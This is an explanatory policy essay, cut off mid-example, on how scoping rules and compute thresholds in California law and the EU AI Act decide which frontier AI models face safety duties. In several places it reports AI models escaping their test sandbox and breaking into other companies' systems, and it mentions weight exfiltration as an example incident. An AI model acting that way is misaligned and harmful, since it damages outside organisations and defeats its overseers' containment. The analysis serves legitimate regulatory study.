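# How Scoping Rules Let Frontier AI Models Escape Safety Requirements

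## How a rule decides which AI systems it covers

In the summer of 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the break-in did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting under SB 53, California's AI safety law.

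A scoping rule decides which systems, developers or events a requirement applies to. Every AI safety law has such rules, and so does every safety framework, the published policy in which a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic says which model capabilities require which safeguards. For frontier models, roughly the most capable models of their time, the scoping rule often matters more than the requirement itself, because even a strict duty to test or report has no effect on a model that the rule leaves out.

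### The parts of a scoping rule

A scoping rule may decide which models (the trained networks themselves), systems (products built around a model, such as a hiring tool), developers or events a law covers. The choice among these matters because an incident-reporting law can cover a company and its model without covering the incident itself.

Nobody can measure a model's risk directly, so most rules choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for risk, and compare it with a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, describes four kinds of proxy. A rule can use a measure of the developer (for example, its number of employees), the resources used to build the model (the computation that went into training it), the model's own properties (its score on a test of finding software flaws) or its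 impact (how many businesses use it). Older laws include examples of each. US limits on lead in children's products depend on a laboratory test of the product, while the EU's Digital Services Act singles out platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

These quantities become known at different times. A developer can estimate training cost before training starts, but can test a model only once it exists and count its users only after release. Bommasani and colleagues point out that if a developer learns after release that the rule applies, a regulator can hardly require it to have handled its training data carefully.

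Safety frameworks mostly use capability thresholds, which describe an ability, such as carrying out a kind of cyberattack unaided. A model's abilities are more closely tied to its risk than its cost is, but they are harder to determine. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, notes that evaluators have no standard method and that showing a model has an ability is far easier than showing it lacks one.

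Some rules set a joint condition, meaning that two or more facts must be true before the rule applies. The amended SB 1047 would have covered a newly trained model only if its training both passed a computation threshold and cost more than $100 million. Exemptions remove systems that would otherwise qualify. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the European Commission's guidelines exclude a specialised model for transcription or weather forecasting from the rules for general-purpose models, even if its training was large enough to qualify.

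Often the developer decides whether a rule covers its own system. It knows the facts best, but it also gains most from a narrow reading. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that self-classification can end in "widespread null compliance". When a company files nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it is ignoring the law or has concluded, perhaps rightly, that the law does not apply. Outside checks would help, but experts disagree about which proxy is easier to check. Bommasani and colleagues think outsiders can rerun a risk test more easily than they can monitor a developer's computers. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* favours computation, because cloud providers already bill by the chip-hour and two evaluators may get different results from the same model. Both checks require access that a developer can refuse unless the law compels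 it.

A rule also has to deal with doubt about whether it applies, which is common because tests of dangerous abilities are often inconclusive. EU law puts the burden of proof on the developer. It presumes that a model trained with more than a set amount of computation has "high-impact capabilities", though the provider may contest this (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report* that several companies chose to treat doubt in a similar way in 2025, releasing new models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The incident-reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois have no presumption like the EU's. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that a company often cannot know whether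 an event meets the conditions for reporting without more information, which incident reports exist to provide.

The last part is review, because a model may gain abilities after its first classification and a threshold may stop matching the risk. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments on the California Report's draft, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". They expect a law without it to stop covering its intended targets by default.

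### Why have thresholds at all

Bommasani and colleagues start from proportionality, the principle that the burden on a developer should match the risk it creates. Thresholds are the standard way to apply this principle, instead of imposing the same duties on everyone who trains a model. They spare small organisations costs that might stop them from innovating. US labour law, for example, exempts businesses with under $500,000 in annual gross revenue from certain record-keeping. Thresholds also help regulators decide where to focus. The Federal Reserve scrutinises banks with $250 billion or more in assets more closely and can supervise small ones more lightly.

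The regulator's workload limits how many AI models a rule can practically cover. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* counts two models trained with more than 10^23 operations in 2017 and more than 200 by the time it was written. A threshold at that level would require officials to read the paperwork for all of them, though most pose no extreme risk.

Arnold and Bernardo accept the common complaint that any threshold is arbitrary, but reply that a speed limit of 65 miles per hour is no less arbitrary than one of 66, and governments set speed limits anyway. Their argument seems right when the proxy tracks risk closely, as speed does, because a little arbitrariness at the margin then does little harm. A proxy that tracks risk poorly causes more trouble, and company size is the clearest example. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built highly influential models as a small company,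 and Bommasani and colleagues observe that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may also count as small by headcount. A size test can also cover a huge firm from another industry that is only trying AI out. For these reasons, Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic size thresholds.

According to a California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53, a committee added a revenue threshold "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Newsom had raised the opposite concern when he vetoed SB 1047. In a passage of his veto message quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he argued that a law aimed only at the most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security".

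### Training compute

Most AI laws with a numerical threshold state it in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) and doesn't depend on how fast the chips were.

For language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Tokens are the word fragments of the training text, counted again each time the model goes over them. For each token, the model first computes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. This estimate comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which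 leaves out some smaller terms, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still teaches it. For a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, the formula counts only the parameters used.

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU's threshold for its stricter tier of general-purpose models is 10^25 FLOP, and California's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26. The same model is therefore well above the EU threshold but at about a third of California's. The developer could have kept it below the EU threshold by stopping training at about 4 trillion tokens, and would have needed about 42 trillion to reach California's. The formula also matches an example from the Commission's guidelines, reported by PPC Land, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion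 parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens.

Training compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer knows both inputs while planning the run, so it can tell in advance whether the model will cross a threshold. There is less agreement on what to count. Estimates usually cover only the final run of initial training, whereas the EU also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Neither total includes the computation a model uses to answer questions after release, although using more of it often improves the answers. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* estimates that techniques applied after initial training can yield gains equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. Even a fivefold gain would make the example model perform like one trained with 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above California's threshold, while its actual count would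 hardly change. Bengio and colleagues find that progress increasingly comes from such techniques.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute should not be the only criterion and works best as an easy first filter for choosing which developers to examine more closely. Arnold and Bernardo view compute more favorably, though they would pair it with capability tests. They point out that when models use the same amount of compute to answer, those with more training tend to do better.

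### Wrong exclusion and wrong inclusion

A threshold on an imperfect proxy can cause wrong exclusions, where a requirement does not cover a system that poses the risk it addresses, or wrong inclusions, where it covers a system that does not pose that risk.

Suppose there are five models. P is a specialised chemistry model, trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, that can design poisons. Q (4 × 10^24 FLOP) and R (2 × 10^25 FLOP) are harmless. S (6 × 10^25 FLOP) and T (3 × 10^26 FLOP) are dangerous.

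| Threshold | Models covered | Wrong exclusions | Wrong inclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | P, Q, R, S, T | none | Q, R |
| 10^25 FLOP | R, S, T | P | R |
| 10^26 FLOP | T | P, S | none |

Raising the compute threshold exempts more harmless models but also more dangerous ones, and lowering it covers more of both. No threshold classifies all five models correctly, because ranking them by compute gives a different order than ranking them by danger. Only a better proxy for danger, or a second one, can reduce both kinds of error at once.

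Model P has a real counterpart in MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool described in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Researchers had it search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, and it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, addressed this kind of model with a second, lower threshold. The threshold was 10^26 FLOP for models in general and 10^23 FLOP for those trained mainly on biological sequence data.

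Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm comes from wrongly including a system and from wrongly leaving one out. If the duty is only to send a short report, a wrong inclusion wastes a few hours, so the threshold can be low. For this reason, Arnold and Llerena argue that light reporting duties should cover a wide range of events and that narrow definitions should be kept for heavier duties.

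The balance between wrong exclusions and wrong inclusions also shifts over time, even if the threshold stays fixed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, there are four doublings in three years, and a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP to train takes about 6 × 10^24, which is below both the Californian and the European thresholds. Wrong inclusions can also increase over the same period, because cheaper chips bring more ordinary models above a fixed threshold and experience may show that some large models are safe.

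### Out of scope, or in breach

A developer may not have done what a safety rule requires for one of four reasons. The rule may never have covered the system, as with the example model under California's threshold. The system may have met the general test but been exempted by a clause, as Arnold and Bernardo suggest for some small businesses and open-source developers. Someone with authority may have granted a waiver, which is formal permission not to meet a requirement that does apply. Or the requirement may have applied in full and the developer did not comply.

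Unlike non-compliance, the general line, exemptions and waivers are matters of scope, because the rules, or a decision under them, release the developer from the duty. They differ in who decides and when. Legislators draw the general line and write the exemptions before they know the cases, while a waiver is decided later, on the facts of one case. Engineering bodies such as NASA have formal procedures for waivers and for tailoring, the documented adjustment of a standard to one project. For AI, Arnold and Bernardo propose something close to a waiver, in which certain duties could stop applying to a model if months of use showed that it had not materially added to a given risk. The rules for such a process have to specify what evidence the developer must bring, whether a regulator or the developer decides, and how long the relief lasts.

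The four can look identical from outside, but they need different remedies. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the news site Mission Local. A large developer that breaches SB 53 faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny, whereas a wrong exclusion is fixed by rewriting the rule. A developer that falls outside one requirement can still be subject to other laws. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, using its law against unfair and unlawful business practices, according to Smalley (2026), *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*.

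An accusation of non-compliance can also turn into an argument about scope. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that the company's own framework requires when cybersecurity risk is high. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, whose wording the company called "ambiguous".

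## The EU's training-compute threshold for systemic risk

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts general-purpose AI models into two tiers. A model's provider is the company that places it on the EU market under its own name. All providers must meet documentation and copyright requirements. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the upper tier, must also test for dangerous abilities and reduce the risks they find. A model normally enters the upper tier when its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP.

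### What the upper tier adds

Articles 53 and 54 contain the duties common to both tiers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. A provider that releases a lower-tier model openly and free of charge only has to adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

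Article 55 adds the safety duties for providers in the upper tier. They must evaluate their models with standardised methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) and protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse. These duties also apply to openly released models. The provider of a dangerous model in the lower tier must have a copyright policy, but Articles 53 and 54 do not require it to find out whether the model can help someone attack a power grid.

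Both tiers cover only general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10^23 because training a model with a billion parameters typically takes about that much compute. A smaller model also qualifies if it handles a wide range of tasks. A chemistry model that can only design molecules falls outside both tiers under the exception for specialised models, however dangerous it is and however much compute its training took.

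### A fixed number for a moving test

Under Article 51, a model belongs in the systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Training compute is only a proxy for this test. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

The definition is relative, and the European Commission expects the level it describes to rise as the best models improve, but the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP until someone changes it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts the largest training run of 2023, for Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. When the EU settled the Act's terms that December, the threshold was therefore a fifth of the compute used in the world's largest run. The paper also cites an estimate that the compute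 behind frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year. At the lower rate, the largest run would be 64 times bigger after three years, or about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, and a run one three-hundredth of that size would still exceed the threshold.

The threshold therefore matches the definition less well over time. A model can exceed 10^25 FLOP without being close to the most advanced, so by the Act's own standard it should not be included. The Act relies on rebuttal to remove such models and on designation to add capable models that used less compute.

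### Notification and rebuttal

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Because developers set aside computing power before a large training run begins, the Commission expects them to estimate the total beforehand and to notify it then if the estimate passes the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep counting the compute used for as long as the model exists, since later training can raise the total above it.

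The Commission accepts compute estimates that are accurate to within 30%. A provider that honestly estimates 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP may really have used up to 1.04 × 10^25 and crossed the threshold without knowing it. Outsiders will rarely be able to tell, because providers file their notifications through a confidential platform, as the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page sets out.

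When it notifies the European Commission, a provider may argue that its model should "exceptionally" stay out of the upper tier. The Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts if training is unfinished, and strongly advises providers to add details such as the model's architecture and training methods. It will also weigh how far the model exceeds the threshold, which should help the provider of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, since many models today are trained with much more.

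The Commission will not accept safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, as a reason for leaving the upper tier. In its view, the model still poses the risk, and the safeguards are part of how the provider should manage that risk under Article 55. This seems right, because if safeguards took a model out of scope, the provider would no longer have a duty to check that they worked.

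The duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments and end only when the Commission tells the provider that it has accepted them. If the facts later change substantially, the provider must notify the Commission again, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of experts. The Annex XIII criteria, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, start with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of compute, which describe what went into the model. Later criteria, such as benchmark results and the number of business users in the EU, are closer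 to its effects.

Designation works more slowly than the presumption. A provider whose model is above the threshold has its duties from the moment the model qualifies, but a designated provider has them only from the day the Commission informs it, when the model may already have been on the market for months. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

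The Act's definition also covers some models that providers have no duty to notify the European Commission about. Suppose a provider trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that matches the best in the world. By the wording of Article 51, the model has high-impact capabilities and belongs in the upper tier. Yet the Commission states that, until it adopts further rules, providers must notify it only if they pass the compute threshold or make a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. This provider has done neither, so unless it comes forward, the Commission or the panel has to discover the model's abilities for itself.

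An online claim that the Commission has designated a model on capability grounds remains unconfirmed. The law, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade secrets. A complete public list would show whether the claim is true.

### What counts towards 10^25

The European Commission generally wants providers to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities before release. This includes fine-tuning and the training of any existing model whose weights the developer has merged into the new one or used as its starting point.

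The compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote, counts toward the threshold if the data is not public. This includes the compute for text the provider discarded. If it generated 100 samples and trained on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10.

Providers can leave out computation used for safety evaluations, failed experiments, and research that helped only by teaching the staff something. They can also leave out the training of a "parent" model used in distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. This last exclusion matters a good deal because distillation passes on some of the parent's ability.

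Take the model from the earlier example, with 400 billion parameters and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training. Its developer has it write 1 trillion tokens of text for a smaller model. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the text costs

2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

The smaller model has 40 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, including the generated text. Training it takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. How much the developer must report depends on what it did with the generated text.

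| Treatment of the generated text | Compute that counts | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote 1 trillion tokens, used all, kept them private | 4.4 × 10^24 | No |
| Wrote 10 trillion tokens, used the best 1 trillion, kept them private | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Wrote 10 trillion tokens and made them all public | 3.6 × 10^24 | No |

The last two rows describe the same smaller model. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text, which is a fair practical reason. But on a literal reading, a developer could bring a model below the threshold by publishing its training data. None of the rows include the parent's 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put the smaller model at about four times the threshold.

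### The one-third rule for modified models

Many companies further train models that others have built. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If it did, and the original was classified as a model with systemic risk, the company must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties.

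Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A modification using 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP falls below the one-third threshold of 1 × 10^25, so the modifier normally has no duty to evaluate the resulting model. Yet the modification uses nine-tenths of the compute that would put a new model in the upper tier, and the resulting model has had 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP of training in total. If the original provider had done the same extra training, the Commission would regard it as part of the same model's lifecycle, and the provider's safety duties would cover it.

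The answer changes if the modifier does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it. If the original is in the upper tier, the Commission then sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The same modification now uses nearly three times the threshold. A modifier's duties can therefore depend on how much the original developer chose to disclose.

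The rule can also leave a large model with nobody responsible for it. For example, one company might train a model with 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts it in the lower tier, and a second company might modify it using another 0.25 × 10^25 FLOP. The modification uses just under a third of the original model's compute, so the second company does not become a provider. The first company's own model is still at 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The modified model has had 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP of training, yet on a literal reading neither company has to notify the Commission. This can happen with any original model between 0.75 and 1 × 10^25 FLOP. The one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission could decide such a case differently if it learned of it.

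The Commission set the threshold for modifications as a fraction of the original model's training compute because the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed number would be stricter for those who modify large models than for those who modify small ones. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach a third of the original compute, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

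A small experiment shows how far below a third useful modifications can be. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,000 worked solutions that a Google model had written. The result beat o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model released only months before, on competition mathematics. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The Commission's guidelines include a formula for such cases, which multiplies the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. With the speed and the 50% share that the Commission assumes for the same type of chip, this gives

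16 × 1,560 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP.

Alibaba's original training took roughly 3.5 × 10^24 floating-point operations. The researchers would have had to use almost 100,000 times as much compute as they did to reach a third of that.

### Capability without the compute

The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The proxy fails when developers get more capability from the same amount of training, and by 2025 they had several ways to do this.

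One is better algorithms, which at the rate given earlier cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixteenfold in three years. This is less of a problem under the Act's relative definition, because a model that only matches the 2023 frontier no longer has "high-impact capabilities". But the model can still be dangerous. If a model could help an attacker disable a hospital's computers in 2023, one with the same ability can do it today and needs much less compute to train. A definition tied to the best models of the day stops covering such risks as the frontier moves on.

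Some models trained with relatively little compute have reached the frontier too. DeepSeek's V3, a sparse model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The company then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to turn V3 into the reasoning model R1. By DeepSeek's figures, this extra training took about a twentieth as many chip-hours as training V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 39.2% for V3 and 79.2% for o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model.

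R1 therefore matched one of the most advanced models on that test with roughly a third of the compute that triggers the presumption. It scored lower than o1 on a set of graduate-level science questions, and skill at mathematics is weak evidence of danger. But the Act's criterion is whether a model matches the most advanced models, and in January 2025 R1 arguably did.

DeepSeek also tested distillation by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on about 800,000 samples, mostly R1's worked answers. The distilled model solved 72.6% of the competition problems. When DeepSeek instead trained an Alibaba model of the same size with large-scale reinforcement learning, without R1's answers, it solved 47%. Under the Commission's guidelines, none of the compute used to train R1 would count towards the distilled model's total.

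More computation at the time of use also helps. Muennighoff and colleagues raised their model's score on the competition problems from 50% to 57% by preventing it from finishing too early, which made it reason for longer. This did not change the model, so its training-compute count under the Act would stay the same.

Developers with the most compute can also apply the techniques behind these gains to larger models, so compute may still separate the few strongest models from the rest. It is much less reliable for showing that a model below 10^25 FLOP can safely be exempted from the systemic-risk rules, but in practice the threshold exempts such models while designation goes unused.

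### How many models will pass

The threshold can also cover too many models. By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP and two had passed 10^26, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI. Kumar and Manning, working with the Centre for the Governance of AI, cite these figures and forecast how they would grow by the end of 2028.

They start from the world's total compute for AI. Past data suggested that training compute grew 6.3-fold a year, while another forecaster expected AI compute to grow 3.4-fold a year. They weight the second figure three times as heavily as the first, which gives growth of about 4.1-fold a year. They assume that 40% of the total goes into training models for public release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to uses such as research experiments and answering users.

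Next they divide the training compute among models of different sizes, using Epoch's records of 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023. In those years, a group of models ten times larger than another consistently received between 8 and 12.6 times as much compute in total. In 2023, about 90% of all training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They draw the size of the largest run at random from between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute. The simulation then fills each size group with models until its share of compute is used up, and counts how many models exceed each threshold.

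| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Under a fixed threshold, each year adds more models than the year before. If the threshold instead covered only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, the median forecast would stay at 14 to 16 new models a year. This is because compute is divided among model sizes in a steady pattern. A group of models ten times larger gets about ten times the compute in total, but each model in it also uses ten times as much, so every size group contains roughly the same number of models. As the frontier rises, the moving threshold continues to cover one such group, while a fixed threshold covers more groups.

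Kumar and Manning warn against reading their numbers as a count of models under EU law. The forecast is too low because Epoch's records leave out less prominent models, but it also includes some models that will never reach the EU market and others that may not count as general-purpose. It dates from early 2025 and relies on spending patterns that ended in 2023, so the growth it shows is more reliable than the exact totals.

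Each extra model may give the Commission another case to decide. A provider that contests its classification has a right to see its file and to be heard before the Commission rejects its arguments. A few dozen such cases may be manageable, but with 165 models, most of them well behind the frontier, the AI Office could spend much of its time confirming that models do not belong in the systemic-risk category.

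### The argument over updating the threshold

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Article 51, in the text published by ai-act-law.eu, directs it to amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of possible reasons for a change. If the aim is to cover a fixed level of ability, better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because models need less compute to reach that level, but more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because cheaper compute puts more ordinary models above the threshold.

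The Commission's research service coordinated a pool of outside experts who produced six reports on classifying general-purpose models, including one on training-compute thresholds (JRC, 2025). In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported on an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, in which the Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year. The Commission had lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk.

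By April the Commission still had not committed to a change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months. He saw a conflict between keeping the rules current and keeping them predictable. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so changing the threshold can change their duties after they have committed the money.

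The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act that took effect that July, did not settle the matter. It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The law firm Mayer Brown's summary of the package, *EU AI Act News* (2026), lists no change to the compute threshold.

The case for raising the threshold is strong if the concern is workload. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would roughly halve the number of models covered by 2028. But it would still miss models like R1, which already fell below the existing threshold. The Commission would depend more heavily on designation to bring in such models, but it chose to put off work on the criteria for systemic risk. If it raises the threshold without also looking for capable models below it, it will wrongly include fewer models but wrongly exclude more.

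### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Providers of models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

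The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could alert it to models that providers have not reported. Providers still lack an official technical standard. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested one and instead points providers to a voluntary code of practice.

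In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the first large test of these powers, an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The case has little to do with the 10^25 FLOP threshold. According to the article, it is uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and a developer could argue that this exclusion applies to a model still under test.

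In its guidelines, the European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model under test is therefore arguably on the market already if it is a further development of one on sale. This argument is much weaker for a model produced by a new training run.

Even if the Act covers the model, it may not cover an attack by the model on another company's computers. The Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as incidents that a provider must report, and its examples include a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems. An attack on another company fits that description less clearly. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

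## The EU's exemptions from the high-risk category

The AI Act classifies AI systems, the products companies build on models, separately from the models and without regard to training compute. A system's classification depends mainly on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". So a hiring tool that ranks applicants with a small, cheap model can be high-risk, while a coding assistant built on the world's most capable model usually is not.

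The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works, and make it accurate, secure and open to human oversight. Article 6 sets the scope of these duties. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product or because its use is on a list of sensitive uses, but a system in the second group can qualify for an exemption.

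The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat what the provider writes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation as the evidence of a system's purpose. The provider therefore writes much of the evidence used to classify its own system.

### Safety components of regulated products

EU law already requires safety approval for many products, such as medical devices and lifts. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and if an outside body must assess the product.

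In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component because legislators thought the old one risked covering too much. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, an AI system that decides which floor an idle lift should wait on is not a safety component if the worst it can do is make people wait longer, but it is one if a fault could also open the doors between floors, whatever the manufacturer says it is for.

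The Omnibus also removed from the high-risk category products that need outside approval only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. Machinery is now covered by its own sector's law, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to that law by August 2028.

### The list of uses in Annex III

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed under each area count. The list includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, for example, but not a company's. The Commission must review the list every year and can add uses by delegated act.

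Annex III lists uses rather than abilities, so it does little about the dangers most specific to frontier models. Being able to break into another company's computers does not make an agent sold for writing software high-risk, and only the rules for systemic-risk models address that ability.

Putting a human in charge of the final decision does not exempt a system from the high-risk category. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, and that human oversight is already required for high-risk systems. It takes the same view of safeguards on systemic-risk models.

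### The four grounds for exemption

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system with a listed use if the system meets any one of four conditions. The Commission's draft guidelines illustrate the limits of each condition.

| Ground | Can be exempt | Cannot be exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Checking an applicant's bar membership against the official register | Scoring applications, or labelling them "useful" and "less useful" |
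| Improving finished human work | Flagging errors or contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Auditing completed hiring decisions for inconsistencies | Working out criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparatory task | Giving an official the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

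A preparatory task must come before the assessment, but a narrow procedural task can happen during it. The exemption for detecting patterns gives a system the most room to influence a decision. The system may flag a decision that departs from earlier ones, and a person may then change it, provided they properly review the case again.

Once a system meets one of the conditions, the provider may treat it as posing no significant risk, even if some risk remains, and does not have to show separately that it is safe. The Commission compensates by reading the conditions narrowly and asking whether the system materially influences the decision.

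Small differences in design can decide whether a tool is high-risk. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that writes job descriptions from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has chosen is exempt. If the tool works out the required qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because those requirements affect who can get the job.

A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the four grounds for exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. Merely sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. The hiring audit in the table is exempt if it works on anonymised data, but loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

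### A recruitment assistant, step by step

Suppose a software company builds a recruitment assistant on another developer's frontier model. The first version summarises each application for the recruiter. After an update, the assistant also ranks the candidates by how well they fit the job.

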